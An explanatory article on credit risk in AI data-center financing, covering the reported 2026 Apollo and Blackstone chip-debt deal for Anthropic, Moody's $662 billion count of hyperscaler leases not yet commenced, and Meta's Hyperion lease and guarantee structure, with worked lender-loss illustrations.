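# AI data-center credit risk and the 2026 Apollo loan for Anthropic's chips

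## What was reported in May 2026, and how AI data centers are financed

An AI data center is a building that holds thousands of specialized chips and the power and cooling equipment they need. The largest ones cost tens of billions of dollars, and the companies that want them increasingly borrow the money or get someone else to borrow it for them. The lenders then carry credit risk, which is the risk of losing money because a borrower fails to pay what it owes when due. That risk depends mostly on the project's contracts, especially on who has promised to rent the data center and for how long.

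In late May 2026, a loan drew wide attention to credit risk in AI data centers. Apollo Global Management and Blackstone, two large US investment firms, were looking for investors to join a debt deal of about $36 billion to buy chips for Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. A widely shared article reported the deal together with an earlier warning from Moody's, a major credit rating agency, and an earlier figure from Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok.

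### Dating the story

The article was *662 Billion Reasons To Worry*, from ZeroHedge, a financial site that mixes news with opinion. According to the rest of its headline, Moody's "Raises AI Data-Center Funding Fears" as Apollo shops the deal. The article probably appeared on May 29, because Bloomberg made the deal public on May 28 and a blog summary with the same title, *662 Billion Reasons To Worry* (2026), is dated May 30. Reuters' *Apollo, Blackstone work on $36 billion debt deal for Anthropic* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account on May 28.

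The $662 billion in the headline dates from three months earlier. Moody's published the figure on February 23 in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). It covers leases that five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-center companies, had signed but not yet begun. Slok's figure, $646 billion of hyperscaler spending in 2026, dates from the same week. Apollo's *How Much Is $646 Billion?* (2026) is undated, but the file name of the accompanying chart book (Apollo, 2026) suggests February 22. The figure was public by February 25, when Lichtenberg's Fortune article, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (2026), cited both numbers.

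The oldest part is a remark from Moody's that huge energy needs and uncertain demand for computing may create long-term credit risks. It matches the summary of a twelve-minute Moody's podcast episode, *How Data Centers Are Defying Growth Risks*. The episode's page is undated, but the *Moody's Talks* listing gives May 7, 2025, more than a year before the Anthropic deal. Moody's repeats the remark on an undated web page, *Data centers*, beside research from spring 2025, so its age is easy to miss.

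Moody's does not appear to have issued a separate warning about data centers in late May 2026. Its closest publication is *Seven key ways private credit is changing* (2026), from May 14, which reports on two industry conferences and briefly notes that AI deals now reach tens of billions of dollars. On May 27, Moody's competitor S&P Global (2026) commented on data-center debt, writing that heavy spending was starting to erode the free cash flow of the big technology tenants.

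The older warnings can still be valid, because a lease signed before February still binds the tenant in May. But Moody's was not reacting to the Anthropic loan, and its $662 billion lease count doesn't include Anthropic. That count covers rent due over many years, while Slok's figure is a single year of capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment). Adding either amount to the $36 billion loan would not give a meaningful total.

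### Who owns what, and who pays rent

A working data center needs land, a building, a connection to enough electricity, and chips. One company can own all of it, and hyperscalers often do. In other cases, a developer owns the land, building and power connection and rents them to a tenant that brings its own chips. Gorbounov and Amdekar (2026), who analyze this debt market, call what the developer rents out a "powered shell". Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are smaller companies that own chips and rent out computing power, sometimes from buildings that belong to somebody else. An AI company that rents computing power may own none of the equipment its models run on.

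Rent repays most data-center debt other than the hyperscalers' own. The tenant often signs a lease, a contract to pay for the use of an asset it doesn't own, before the data center is built. The developer uses that lease to get a loan for construction. These first loans typically run for two to five years, enough for construction and the first years of operation, according to *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026), a guide to the market by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Once the tenant moves in, the rent covers running costs and interest, and the rest pays down the loan.

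Usually some of the loan remains when it falls due, and the developer has to refinance, or replace it with a new loan. In Insurance Journal (2026), Moody's describes banks lending first and the bond and private credit markets taking over the debt later. The developer therefore bears refinancing risk, the risk of finding no replacement on affordable terms. Some lenders now avoid this risk. In a report covered by Construction Dive, Moody's observed that a growing number of new loans are structured so that rent from the first lease term repays the construction debt in full, without a lease renewal.

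The tenant's promise to pay therefore matters more than the machines. KBRA, a smaller rating agency, says in *AI Compute Infrastructure* that credit quality depends less on the hardware alone than on how durable the cash flow is. That cash flow may not start until well after the lenders commit. Quinn Emanuel cites project finance lawyers who describe many data-center loans as relying on revenue that is "booked-but-not-billing".

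### What a lender can lose

Suppose a company borrows $100 to buy an asset and pledges the asset as collateral, which means the lenders can take and sell it if the company stops paying. The loan has two layers, called tranches. Senior lenders provide $80 and are repaid first. Junior lenders provide the other $20 and charge a higher interest rate because they are repaid after the senior lenders.

Suppose the company defaults before it has repaid anything.

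| Asset sells for | Senior lenders (lent $80) | Junior lenders (lent $20) |
|---|---|---|
| $70 | Receive $70, lose $10 | Receive nothing, lose $20 |
| $90 | Receive $80, lose nothing | Receive $10, lose $10 |

If the asset sells for $90, it has lost a tenth of its value, but the junior lenders have lost half their money and the senior lenders have lost none. The same loan can therefore attract both very cautious investors and quite adventurous ones.

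A guarantee, also called a backstop in this market, is another company's promise to cover any shortfall on the senior lenders' $80. If the asset sells for $70, the guarantor pays $10, the senior lenders are repaid in full, and the junior lenders still lose everything. The total loss is still $30, but the guarantor now bears $10 of it instead of the senior lenders. The guarantee's value depends on whether the guarantor can still pay in the conditions that made the first company default.

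Refinancing can fail even if the tenant never misses a payment. Suppose rent has reduced the $100 loan to $60 by the time it falls due, but the asset would now sell for only $50. A new lender is unlikely to lend $60 against it, so the owner has to find at least $10 elsewhere or default.

Rating agencies grade how likely lenders are to get their money back. Ratings of Baa3 or better from Moody's, or BBB- or better on the scale S&P uses, count as investment grade. Anything lower is high yield, or junk. In February 2026 Moody's rated Microsoft Aaa, its highest grade, and Oracle Baa2, one step above the bottom of investment grade. *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*, from Moody's, explains a Ba2 rating, two steps below investment grade, for WULF Compute, a company that exists only to own data centers in New York State. The senior and junior tranches of one deal can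 carry different ratings.

Much of the lending is private credit, which means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than bank loans or bonds sold on public markets. (The blog summary of ZeroHedge's article uses the term "private equity" for the Anthropic deal, but private equity means buying ownership of companies, and this deal is debt.) Quinn Emanuel calls private credit the main source of outside money for data centers and puts its outstanding loans to AI-related companies at more than $200 billion, up from almost nothing a few years earlier. Research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cited by Quinn Emanuel, found that banks' exposure to AI-adjacent industries averages only 0.8% of their assets. But banks also lend to private credit funds, and large life insurers hold close to $1 trillion in private credit of all kinds, so losses on a data center could reach institutions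 that never dealt with one.

### Four routes to the money

The same building and chips can sit behind very different debts.

| Route | Who owes the debt | What repays it | What lenders can claim after a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own cash and bonds | The hyperscaler | Income from its whole business | The company as a whole |
| Lease from a developer | The developer | Rent from its tenants | Usually the building and its leases |
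| Project debt in an SPV | A company created for one project | Rent from that project, plus any guarantee | That project only |
| Chip-backed debt | The owner of the chips | Payments from those who use the chips | The chips and the customer contracts |

**Own cash and bonds.** This is the safest route for lenders, because a company like Microsoft would still have its software revenue if a data center failed. But cash flow may not cover the spending. Moody's expects the five hyperscalers and CoreWeave to spend about $800 billion in 2026, compared with $644 billion of cash flow after dividends in the year to June, according to a December 2026 report on the Thai news site RYT9. Bonds fill part of the gap. The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026) gives S&P's count of US hyperscalers' direct borrowing, which was $115 billion in the first quarter of 2026, after $70 billion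 in all of 2025. Quinn Emanuel counts about $121 billion of hyperscaler bonds for 2025, more than four times the five-year average. The two counts don't cover the same things.

**Lease from a developer.** The developer does the borrowing, and the tenant avoids the cost of construction. But the tenant loses some flexibility because, as Moody's notes, it can't sell a leased data center or pledge it to borrow more. Leases in the US used to run for 10 to 15 years. Hyperscalers now want shorter first terms with options to renew, which IFR attributes to fears that chips will quickly become obsolete. A landlord with a short lease on a long-lived building needs other protection, and often gets a residual value guarantee. If the tenant leaves and the building is worth less than an agreed amount, the tenant pays the difference.

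When a tenant's credit is weak, a third party's backing can reassure lenders. In October 2025 TeraWulf, a former bitcoin miner, sold $3.2 billion of junk-rated bonds at 7.75% interest to build a data center in Barker, New York. The tenant, a small neocloud called Fluidstack, has ten-year leases. Few investors would have lent so much on Fluidstack's credit alone, but Google agreed to take over the leases or pay a termination fee if Fluidstack fails. In return Google received rights to buy up to 14% of TeraWulf. Quinn Emanuel reports that investors placed orders for about $10 billion of the bonds.

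**Project debt in an SPV.** A special-purpose vehicle, or SPV, is a company created for one transaction to own the asset and owe the debt. Unlike an ordinary developer, it has no other buildings or income. Meta used an SPV called Beignet Investor for Hyperion, its planned data center in Louisiana. Meta owns 20% of Beignet, and the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80%. Beignet raised about $27 billion in loans from Pimco, BlackRock, Apollo and others, along with $3 billion of Blue Owl's own money. It will own the site, lease it to Meta and use the rent to repay the lenders.

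The $27 billion does not appear as debt in Meta's accounts, and if the project fails, the lenders have no general claim on Meta. They do have the lease and a residual value guarantee from Meta of up to $28 billion, so Meta still has substantial economic exposure to the debt despite being legally separate from it.

CoreWeave made chip-backed debt prominent. In May 2024 it arranged a $7.5 billion facility led by Blackstone, pledging its graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) and its customer contracts as security. Only part of the debt was investment grade, and the average interest rate was roughly 11%. By 2026 such loans were familiar enough that Moody's (2026) held a webinar covering what supports an investment-grade rating for them.

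The Anthropic deal combines chip-backed debt with an SPV. The Next Web's *Apollo and Blackstone shop a $36bn debt deal* (2026) reports that the SPV borrows the money, buys Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps Google develop the chips, backstops the largest tranches.

### Why buildings and chips make different collateral

Moody's gives data centers a useful life of 15 years or more, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Moody’s AI Spending Surge Will Keep Driving Hyperscaler Race*. Moody's February report gives the key technology inside them four to six years. Moody's also noted in Capacity's *Data centre investments could reach $3tn in five years* (2026) that chips are the largest part of the cost, so the largest expense is for equipment that wears out before the rest of the data center.

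If the $100 asset loses the same amount of value every year, a building with a 20-year life is worth $85 after three years, and chips with a five-year life are worth $40. If the borrower has repaid nothing by then, the building still covers the senior lenders' $80, but the chips cover only half of it. Lenders against chips therefore need their money back quickly, ideally within the first customer contract. Real prices don't fall in a straight line, and a shortage of computing power can hold them up for years, but the lender can't know in advance whether that will happen. KBRA's *AI Compute Financings* (2026) rightly identifies the main uncertainty as whether customers will still pay an attractive price to use the chips when the first contract ends, since the chips will probably still work.

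Quinn Emanuel stresses that AI data-center buildings are purpose-built, with cooling, power and layouts designed for racks of GPUs, and that converting one to ordinary cloud computing is expensive. A lender who seizes one during a slump in AI may therefore find few buyers. The buildings' long life also encourages long-term debt. Ruth Yang of S&P complained in Fortune (2025) that data-center deals run for 20 to 30 years, even though nobody can picture the technology five years out.

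When a data-center lease comes up for renewal, the tenant has to decide whether to fill the building with new chips, which Moody's describes as a much larger investment decision than the lease. If the tenant decides against the chips, it has no reason to renew the lease. A lender that financed the building, which may stand for decades, is therefore exposed every few years to the tenant's decision about chips.

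## 2024 to January 2026: Moody's on power supply and uncertain demand for computing

Moody's podcast *Huge demand for data centers right now masks underlying credit risks* (July 17, 2024) warned about uncertain demand almost two years before the company's remark on energy and demand resurfaced in May 2026. At the time, Moody's forecast that investment in new data-center capacity would exceed $2 trillion worldwide over five years, driven by cloud services, AI products and cryptocurrencies. But customers might eventually need less capacity than this investment would provide, either because real demand fell short or because better technology did the same work with less. John Medina, a senior vice president at Moody's Ratings, discussed what this uncertainty meant for almost every kind of lender, from banks to private credit funds. The episode's summary does not mention energy.

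Moody's added energy to its warning in the May 2025 podcast with Medina and his colleague Ryan Wobbrock. By then it thought investment could top $2 trillion in four years instead of five. Moody's explained its worry about demand in research from that spring. It expected growth in capacity to level off at some point, but the timing was getting harder to predict because huge AI campuses had become a second source of growth besides cloud computing. US tariff increases had also weakened the world economy and made future investment less certain.

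Moody's outlook of January 12, 2026 raised the estimate to at least $3 trillion over five years. According to Insurance Journal, this covers servers and other computing equipment, buildings, and new power capacity. Much of the money was to come from Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Oracle, Meta and CoreWeave. Connect CRE's *Moody's: Global Data Center Spending to Reach $3T* gives the forecast for their combined spending as nearly $400 billion in 2025, $500 billion in 2026 and $600 billion in 2027. If it then stayed at $600 billion a year, these six companies alone would spend $2.9 trillion from 2026 through 2030, so the $3 trillion estimate is low.

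Spending soon exceeded the forecast. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, put capital expenditure by five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. In *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, the IEA expected a further 75% increase in 2026, to more than $700 billion. By December 2026, Moody's figure for its six companies was about $800 billion. Some of this spending may not be for data centers, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between spending and the forecast. In July 2026, *Sustainable debt finds a niche in data centers* (Venkataraman, 2026) still used Moody's estimate of at least $3 trillion.

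Heavy spending by the big technology companies helps developers find tenants today, but developers looking for tenants in 2036 will have to compete with all the capacity that spending creates.

### How a late power connection becomes a credit problem

A developer owes interest from the day it draws on its construction loan. The loan usually includes money to pay that interest until the planned opening, and perhaps for a few months more. The tenant typically starts paying rent only when the developer hands over a working data center. If the utility connects the site a year late, the developer still owes interest but collects no rent, even if the building is finished. It then has to use its own cash, borrow more or default. A long enough delay may also allow the tenant to cancel the lease, the lender's main reason for making the loan.

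Construction Dive reports that rents for large data centers in northern Virginia, the world's largest data-center market, were $130 to $190 per kilowatt per month in 2025. At those rates, the owner of a 100-megawatt data center loses $13 million to $19 million in rent for every month the data center is without power.

S&P Global's *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026) describes the same chain, from late power to deferred revenue to a shortage of cash. Lending to several developers doesn't fully protect a lender, according to S&P, because developers cluster in the few regions with plenty of power, and one regional shortage can delay many of them together. They also depend on the same equipment suppliers and credit markets. S&P therefore sees a growing risk that they will default at the same time.

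The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, suggests that power will stay scarce. Data centers could use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, roughly double their present use, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Local figures matter more to lenders than the global total, because a data center in Virginia can't use spare power in Norway. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney (2026) reported that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would together need more power than the area's current peak demand. Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 gigawatts, about the peak demand of the United Kingdom.

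S&P's *2026 Trends in Data Center Services & Infrastructure* forecasts continuing need for data centers but warns that some planned projects may be late or never happen. Lenders lose nothing when a developer cancels a project before borrowing, but they lose money when a project is half built and the power doesn't arrive.

In *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, the IEA counts more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects stuck in connection queues worldwide. That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so it isn't a count of waiting data centers. The IEA also estimates that better grid technology and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 gigawatts connect in the near term. Some of the shortage therefore comes from regulation, which governments can change faster than utilities can build power lines.

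Grid equipment takes longer to build than data centers. O'Sullivan (2026) writes in *Data centers and AI* that a data center takes two to three years to build, and a high-voltage line or substation about twice as long. Power transformers that once arrived within a year now take two to four. O'Sullivan doesn't make clear which of these figures come from the IEA, so they are only a rough guide. But if they are about right, a data center started on the same day as its grid connection would stand idle for two or three years after it was finished. A first loan of two to five years could fall due before the data center earned any rent.

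A developer can avoid some of the wait by generating electricity on site, often with gas turbines, but somebody has to pay for the turbines and fuel and keep the turbines running. O'Sullivan lists Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google among the companies that have signed agreements for large turbines. In its 2026 webinar *Credit trends in recent US data center and GPU financings*, Moody's treated on-site power as an emerging credit question, along with insurance and the ease of transferring a lease to another tenant.

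Tenants in a hurry have also begun to take on some of the risk of delay. Moody's warned in January that many new data centers may be late, and Construction Dive reports that more tenants now agree to leave power and other essential utilities out of the conditions for completion. The developer can then meet those conditions even if the utility is late. This protects the developer's lenders only if the tenant can afford to pay for a building it can't yet use, which Microsoft could do for years but a start-up might not.

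Rating agencies already take the risk of delay into account. In November 2025 the bitcoin miner Cipher Mining announced $1.4 billion of notes at 7.125% interest to help pay for a data center in Texas. Cipher had just signed deals with Amazon Web Services and with Fluidstack, the neocloud that also rents from TeraWulf. Fitch, the third large rating agency, still rated the notes BB-, three steps below investment grade. Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining's $1.4 billion secured notes at 'BB-'* (2025) attributes the rating to "elevated completion risk", mainly because of Cipher's tight schedule.

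### How weak demand becomes a credit problem

Weak demand takes longer to affect the lender, because a tenant with a ten-year lease has to keep paying even if it no longer needs the space. By the time the lease ends, other developers may have built too much, or newer chips may need more power and cooling than the building can supply. The tenant can then leave or ask for a lower rent. If it leaves, the landlord may have to refit the building before anyone else will take it. Either way, the building brings in less rent, so it's worth less, and the next lender will offer a smaller loan against it.

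In a hypothetical example, a developer borrows $1 billion at 7% interest to build a data center and leases it to a tenant for ten years. The rent after running costs, or net rent, is $130 million a year. Interest and scheduled repayments, together called debt service, are $100 million a year. Lenders divide net rent by debt service to get the debt service coverage ratio, in this case 1.3. If the tenant renews at terms that cut net rent by 30%, to $91 million, the ratio falls to 0.91 and the owner has to find another $9 million a year elsewhere.

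| Illustration | Rent after running costs | Debt service | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | $130 million | $100 million | 1.30 |
| Tenant renews at 30% less | $91 million | $100 million | 0.91 |
| Data center opens a year late | $130 million | $107 million | 1.21 |
| Opens a year late, then renews at 30% less | $91 million | $107 million | 0.85 |

The last two rows assume that the lender adds $70 million in interest for the missing year to the loan. Power delays make the demand problem worse, because a data center that opens late starts with more debt.

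Refinancing is even harder. After ten years of scheduled payments, the developer still owes about $585 million. Suppose the loan falls due then and a new lender also requires coverage of 1.3. At that coverage, rent of $91 million allows only $70 million a year in debt service, which supports a loan of about $410 million on the old terms. The developer would have to find the other $175 million or default.

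A 30% cut would be severe, but rents have moved quickly before. In northern Virginia, the midpoint of Construction Dive's reported range rose from $130 to $160 per kilowatt per month between 2024 and 2025. A return to the 2024 level would be a cut of about 19%. In the illustration, that would reduce coverage to 1.06, leaving barely enough rent to cover the debt payments. Coverage would fall below 1 if rent dropped by more than 23%. Moody's did not forecast such a fall, and in its January outlook it did not expect higher prices to reduce demand.

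The two risks Moody's described, limited power and uncertain demand, also partly offset each other. If utilities can't connect new data centers, developers can't oversupply the market, and landlords whose buildings already have power can charge more. The worst case for lenders is a sudden end to the power shortage, because many delayed data centers would then open at once, with extra debt, just as tenants gained a choice of where to go.

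### Who is exposed

Developers lose first because they own the project and owe the debt. Many landlords are real estate investment trusts (REITs), companies that own property and pay most of their income to shareholders. Moody's was fairly calm about the REITs it rates. It said new technology could make their older buildings obsolete, but thought their varied portfolios and cautious growth would help if vacancies rose and rents fell. Some of their buildings are in places where power or other resources are scarce, which limits competition.

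An electric utility that builds power plants and lines for data centers that never open has to recover the cost from its other customers or bear it itself. In 2025 Moody's saw regulated US utilities taking steps to limit this risk, and believed they would have time to adjust their plans to actual demand. A utility can protect itself and its customers by waiting for firm commitments before building a line, but this can delay the data center, leaving the developer to pay interest for longer.

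Investors can also be exposed through securitization, which means pooling loans or rents and selling investors the right to the payments. The payments come from mortgages on business property in commercial mortgage-backed securities (CMBS), and from other income, such as data-center rent, in asset-backed securities (ABS). Moody's counted more than $9 billion of data-center securitizations through April 2025, split almost equally between the two types. US issuance of data-center ABS alone reached about $15 billion in 2025, according to Insurance Journal, and Moody's expected it to grow considerably in 2026, partly because issuers would include construction loans.

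Moody's saw particular risk in securities backed by turnkey data centers, where the landlord supplies the power and cooling equipment as well as the building. A turnkey landlord has to pay for upgrades to keep the space attractive, while a landlord that rents out a bare shell can leave most of them to the tenant. Paying for upgrades leaves less of the rent for investors, even if every tenant stays.

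### What protects lenders, and the case of WULF Compute

A long lease to a strong tenant is the best protection, especially if the rent repays the whole loan before the lease ends. Moody's finds such full repayment in a growing number of new projects, where the first leases often run for more than 15 years. In the illustration, repaying $1 billion over a 15-year lease takes about $110 million a year, so coverage falls from 1.3 to 1.18. The lender accepts lower coverage each year so that repayment doesn't depend on the tenant renewing. This seems a good trade if the tenant is Microsoft, but a much worse one if the tenant may not last 15 years.

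WULF Compute, the TeraWulf subsidiary behind the Barker bonds, shows how these protections fit together. It is turning a former industrial site in New York into several data centers. Besides Google's support for Fluidstack, the largest tenant, and long leases on most of the capacity, Moody's points to several rules that the financing imposes on the company:

- WULF Compute has to repay part of the debt on a fixed schedule, so it will owe less if it has to refinance.
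- Rent goes into a controlled account, known as a lockbox, which pays out in a set order. The owner can't take money out ahead of the lenders.
- A reserve account holds cash for debt payments in case the rent falls short.
- The company can't freely take on more debt, which might otherwise compete with the existing lenders for the same rent.

These rules work better against a rent cut than against the loss of a tenant. Suppose the data center in the illustration had a reserve of $50 million, enough for six months of debt service. After the 30% rent cut, the reserve would cover the $9 million annual shortfall for more than five years. If the tenant left and nobody replaced it, the reserve would be gone in six months.

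Even with all this and Google's support, Moody's rated WULF Compute only Ba2. It names construction, dependence on a few tenants and experience in the sector among the risks it examined, but doesn't say how much each counted. Construction probably explains much of the rating, because Google's promise doesn't ensure that the data centers are built on time. Dependence on a few tenants matters too, because Google supports only Fluidstack's leases.

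### Moody's case for continued demand

In spring 2025, Moody's reported that demand for AI computing still exceeded supply, even though the hyperscalers were spending billions to catch up, and expected demand to keep growing exponentially in the months ahead. In January 2026, it considered the construction race still in its early stages and forecast double-digit growth in capacity through at least the end of the year. The first data centers of more than 300 megawatts were about to open.

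Data from S&P support this view. In North America, data-center capacity grew by 8% in 2020 and by 19% in both 2024 and 2025. S&P found that the share in use also rose, whereas overbuilding should have left more space empty. This is good evidence that developers had not overbuilt so far, but it isn't conclusive for data centers that will open in 2028 or for leases that end in 2036.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* shows why forecasts that far ahead are so difficult. Electricity use by AI-focused data centers rose by 50% in 2025, three times as fast as for data centers overall. But efficiency, the number of users and the kinds of work AI does are all changing quickly. More efficient chips reduce the power needed for each task, while new uses can need far more power.

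Medina forecast in January that the new capacity "will be needed at some point in the next 10 years or so", but said the pace of adoption was hard to predict. He gave the example of ChatGPT, which hadn't existed a few years before and now used a great deal of computing power.

Some lenders could lose money even if Medina's forecast is right. A lender with a 15-year lease from a strong tenant can wait ten years for demand to arrive, because the tenant pays rent in the meantime. A lender whose loan falls due in three years can't wait that long unless someone else refinances it. The forecast should reassure lenders against chips the least, because chips bought today will probably be obsolete in ten years.

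Capacity reports that experienced companies renting out GPUs to large technology companies were increasingly able to keep using the chips after their first contracts ended. Moody's thought that if older chips proved useful for longer, their owners might be able to borrow from more kinds of lenders and on better terms.

In most cases, though, lenders relied more on the tenant than on any forecast. Moody's expected large technology companies' credit to keep supporting long leases on new hyperscale data centers, even where a start-up such as OpenAI or Anthropic used most of the capacity. If the start-up failed, the larger company would still owe the rent. This strongly protects the landlord's lenders, but it leaves the technology companies with long commitments that may not yet appear as debt in their accounts. Moody's took up this problem the following month.

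## February 2026: Moody's counts $662 billion of leases that have not begun

On February 23, 2026, Moody's accounting analysts David Gonzales and Alastair Drake published a tally of the rent that five hyperscalers had promised to pay. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reported $969 billion of future lease payments in their latest filings. More than two thirds of this, $662 billion, was for leases that had not begun. The companies had signed these leases, but the landlords had not yet handed over the property, typically because it was still being built or construction was about to start.

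The other $307 billion was for leases already running. It consisted of $202 billion for operating leases, which work like ordinary rent, and $105 billion for finance leases, which are closer to buying an asset in installments. The companies already report these leases as liabilities, and some are for things other than data centers. Lichtenberg described the whole $969 billion as data centers that have yet to be built, which is wrong for almost a third of it.

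Moody's also gave figures for earlier years, though none for finance leases in 2022 and 2023.

| End of year | Operating leases | Finance leases | Not yet commenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $140 billion | No figure | $71 billion |
| 2023 | $157 billion | No figure | $152 billion |
| 2024 | $172 billion | $62 billion | $231 billion |
| 2025 | $202 billion | $105 billion | $662 billion |

Payments due on operating leases already under way grew by 44% in three years, while payments due on leases that had not yet begun grew more than ninefold, mostly in 2025. The five companies must have signed at least $431 billion of new leases that year, and probably more, because some of the leases in the 2024 figure will have begun in the meantime.

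When ZeroHedge put the $662 billion in its headline in May, the figure was already too low. Meta's leases not yet commenced had risen from about $104 billion at the end of 2025 to $183 billion at the end of March, according to Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note in its quarterly accounts. They reached $279 billion by the end of June, and Meta signed about $68 billion more in July, as BTW Media reported. Sean (2026), in *Leases Not Yet Commenced*, a guide for investors, put the total for all five companies at about $1.3 trillion in November, roughly twice the February count. (A later Moody's figure of $2.8 trillion, reported by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, also includes purchase contracts and guarantees.)

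### When a signed lease becomes debt

In accounting, a lease begins on the day the landlord makes the property available to the tenant. If Microsoft signs a lease in 2026 for a data center that opens in 2029, it records the liability on its balance sheet in 2029. Until then, the promised rent appears only in a footnote to the accounts.

GlobeSt (2026) explains that the rule exists because a company doesn't yet have a liability for something it hasn't received. This is partly sensible, because if power never arrives at a site, the handover may not happen and some of the $662 billion may never fall due. The rest will reach the balance sheets over many years. By November, according to Sean, Microsoft's signed leases had start dates as late as its 2034 fiscal year, and Meta's had start dates as late as 2036.

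Moody's counts leases as debt once they begin. It adds them and some guarantees to a company's reported borrowing to get what it calls adjusted debt. Moody's calculated that the $662 billion equals 113% of the five companies' existing adjusted debt, which implies that this debt is about $586 billion.

That percentage is too high as a forecast of new debt because the $662 billion is undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 2040 counts as much as a dollar due next year. When a lease begins, the company records a discounted liability, in which later payments count for less. Moody's acknowledges this in an endnote, saying it expects the eventual debt adjustment to be a lower percentage. Lichtenberg repeated the 113% without that caveat.

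By a rough calculation, discounting reduces the $662 billion of lease payments to about $458 billion of added debt, or 78% of the existing total. This assumes that all the leases start at once, that the companies pay in equal amounts over 15 years, and that the discount rate is 5%. Longer leases or a higher discount rate would reduce the percentage further.

An increase of 78% would still be very large, but if the data centers raised the companies' earnings at the same rate, the companies could carry the debt about as easily as they do now. Moody's expects higher earnings to offset part of the increase in debt but considers the growth and profitability of the AI market very uncertain.

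### Likely payments that the accounts leave out

The study's title warns that reported lease commitments "may understate economic risk". The $662 billion includes only reported commitments, so the warning is about payments that two accounting rules can exclude from that total.

The first concerns renewals. A tenant counts the rent for renewal years only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's takes to mean a probability above 70%. This rarely caused trouble in the US in the past, because tenants had good economic reasons to renew and so recorded liabilities that matched the time they expected to use the property.

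AI data centers are different because the first leases are shorter and the future is harder to predict. A hyperscaler may not take over a building until two or three years after signing. If the first lease then runs for four years, the company won't have to decide whether to renew until six or seven years after signing. Its AI strategy may have changed by then, so it can honestly say today that it isn't 70% sure it will renew.

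The other rule concerns residual value guarantees. US companies generally record a guarantee at its fair value when they give it, and Moody's adds it to debt if the amount is material. But a residual value guarantee inside a tenant's own lease is an exception. The tenant records an expected payout only if the payout is "probable". (The exception presumably doesn't cover Broadcom's guarantee in the Anthropic deal, because Broadcom isn't the tenant.)

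The tenant owes a payout only if it leaves and the property is worth less than the agreed amount. If the tenant will probably stay, the payout isn't probable, no matter how far the property's value might fall.

Together, the two rules leave a gap in the middle:

| Tenant's chance of renewing | Counts the renewal rent? | Records a payout on the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Yes | No |
| 60% | No | No |
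| 10% | No | Yes, if the property will probably be worth less than the agreed amount |

If the chance of renewal is 60%, renewal is likely but not reasonably certain, and leaving isn't probable. The company therefore records neither the renewal rent nor the guarantee, even though it will have to either renew or leave. Leaving may cost nothing if the property has held its value, but if the property has lost a lot of value, both choices are expensive.

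Moody's considers it reasonable for the companies to treat renewal as uncertain and to value a guarantee at or near zero before they have taken over the property. But it objects that in later years a company could go a long time without updating its estimate of what the guarantee might cost, even while the property was losing value. Moody's wants investors to see any material change in that estimate, because a rising expected payout would be an early sign of trouble.

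### Meta's Louisiana campus

Moody's uses Meta's Hyperion project as its example. Beignet, the SPV behind it, sold $27.3 billion of debt to pay for a campus of about two gigawatts, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject*. Meta's leases begin in 2029 and last four years, with total rent of about $12.3 billion. Meta can then renew them for a total of up to 20 years. *Credit's role in the AI Buildout*, from High Yield Harry's credit newsletter, describes this as five four-year terms, with rent starting on June 1, 2029.

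The rent from the first lease term is too small to repay the debt. High Yield Harry gives the interest rate as 6.58%, or about $1.8 billion a year on $27.3 billion, while the rent averages about $3.1 billion a year. Even if all the rent went to the lenders, Beignet would still owe them about $22 billion after four years. Repaying that balance would require a lease renewal or another source of money.

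The other source is the residual value guarantee, which covers the first 16 years of operations. If the residual value falls below a threshold and certain other conditions are met, Meta has to make up the difference. The threshold starts at about $28 billion, slightly more than the debt, and declines over time. In its accounts for 2025, Meta judged that a payment was not probable and recorded no liability.

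What might Meta actually pay? The answer depends on numbers that nobody knows yet, so the following cases use assumed values.

If Meta uses all four renewal options and the rent stays the same, it will pay $12.3 billion in each of five terms, or $61.5 billion in total. The footnote shows only the first term's $12.3 billion.

This example assumes that Meta does not renew its lease and leaves in 2033, when the threshold has declined to $25 billion and the campus is worth $15 billion. Meta would owe the $10 billion difference. Including rent, it would have paid $22.3 billion for four years of use.

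| | Renews until 2049 (assumed) | Leaves in 2033 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $61.5 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Payment under the guarantee | None | $10 billion |
| Total | $61.5 billion | $22.3 billion |
| Average cost per year of use | $3.1 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Rent in the footnote before the lease commences | $12.3 billion | $12.3 billion |
| Liability recorded for the guarantee at the end of 2025 | None | None |

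If Meta does not renew, the lenders should be repaid in full. Beignet would have $10 billion in cash from Meta and a campus worth $15 billion, against debt of about $22 billion. Meta would bear most of the loss in the campus's value.

The guarantee also affects whether Meta would want to leave. In the example, Meta would pay $10 billion to leave in 2033 or $12.3 billion to stay for another four years. For the extra $2.3 billion, it would keep a two-gigawatt campus until 2037, though it might face another payment if it left then. If the campus were worth $25 billion or more, Meta could leave without paying.

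When Meta announced the venture, it said the short leases would give it "long-term strategic flexibility". They do so mostly in a strong market, when another tenant would want the campus. Meta would have to pay heavily to leave in a weak market, so a four-year lease with a large guarantee can work much like a longer lease.

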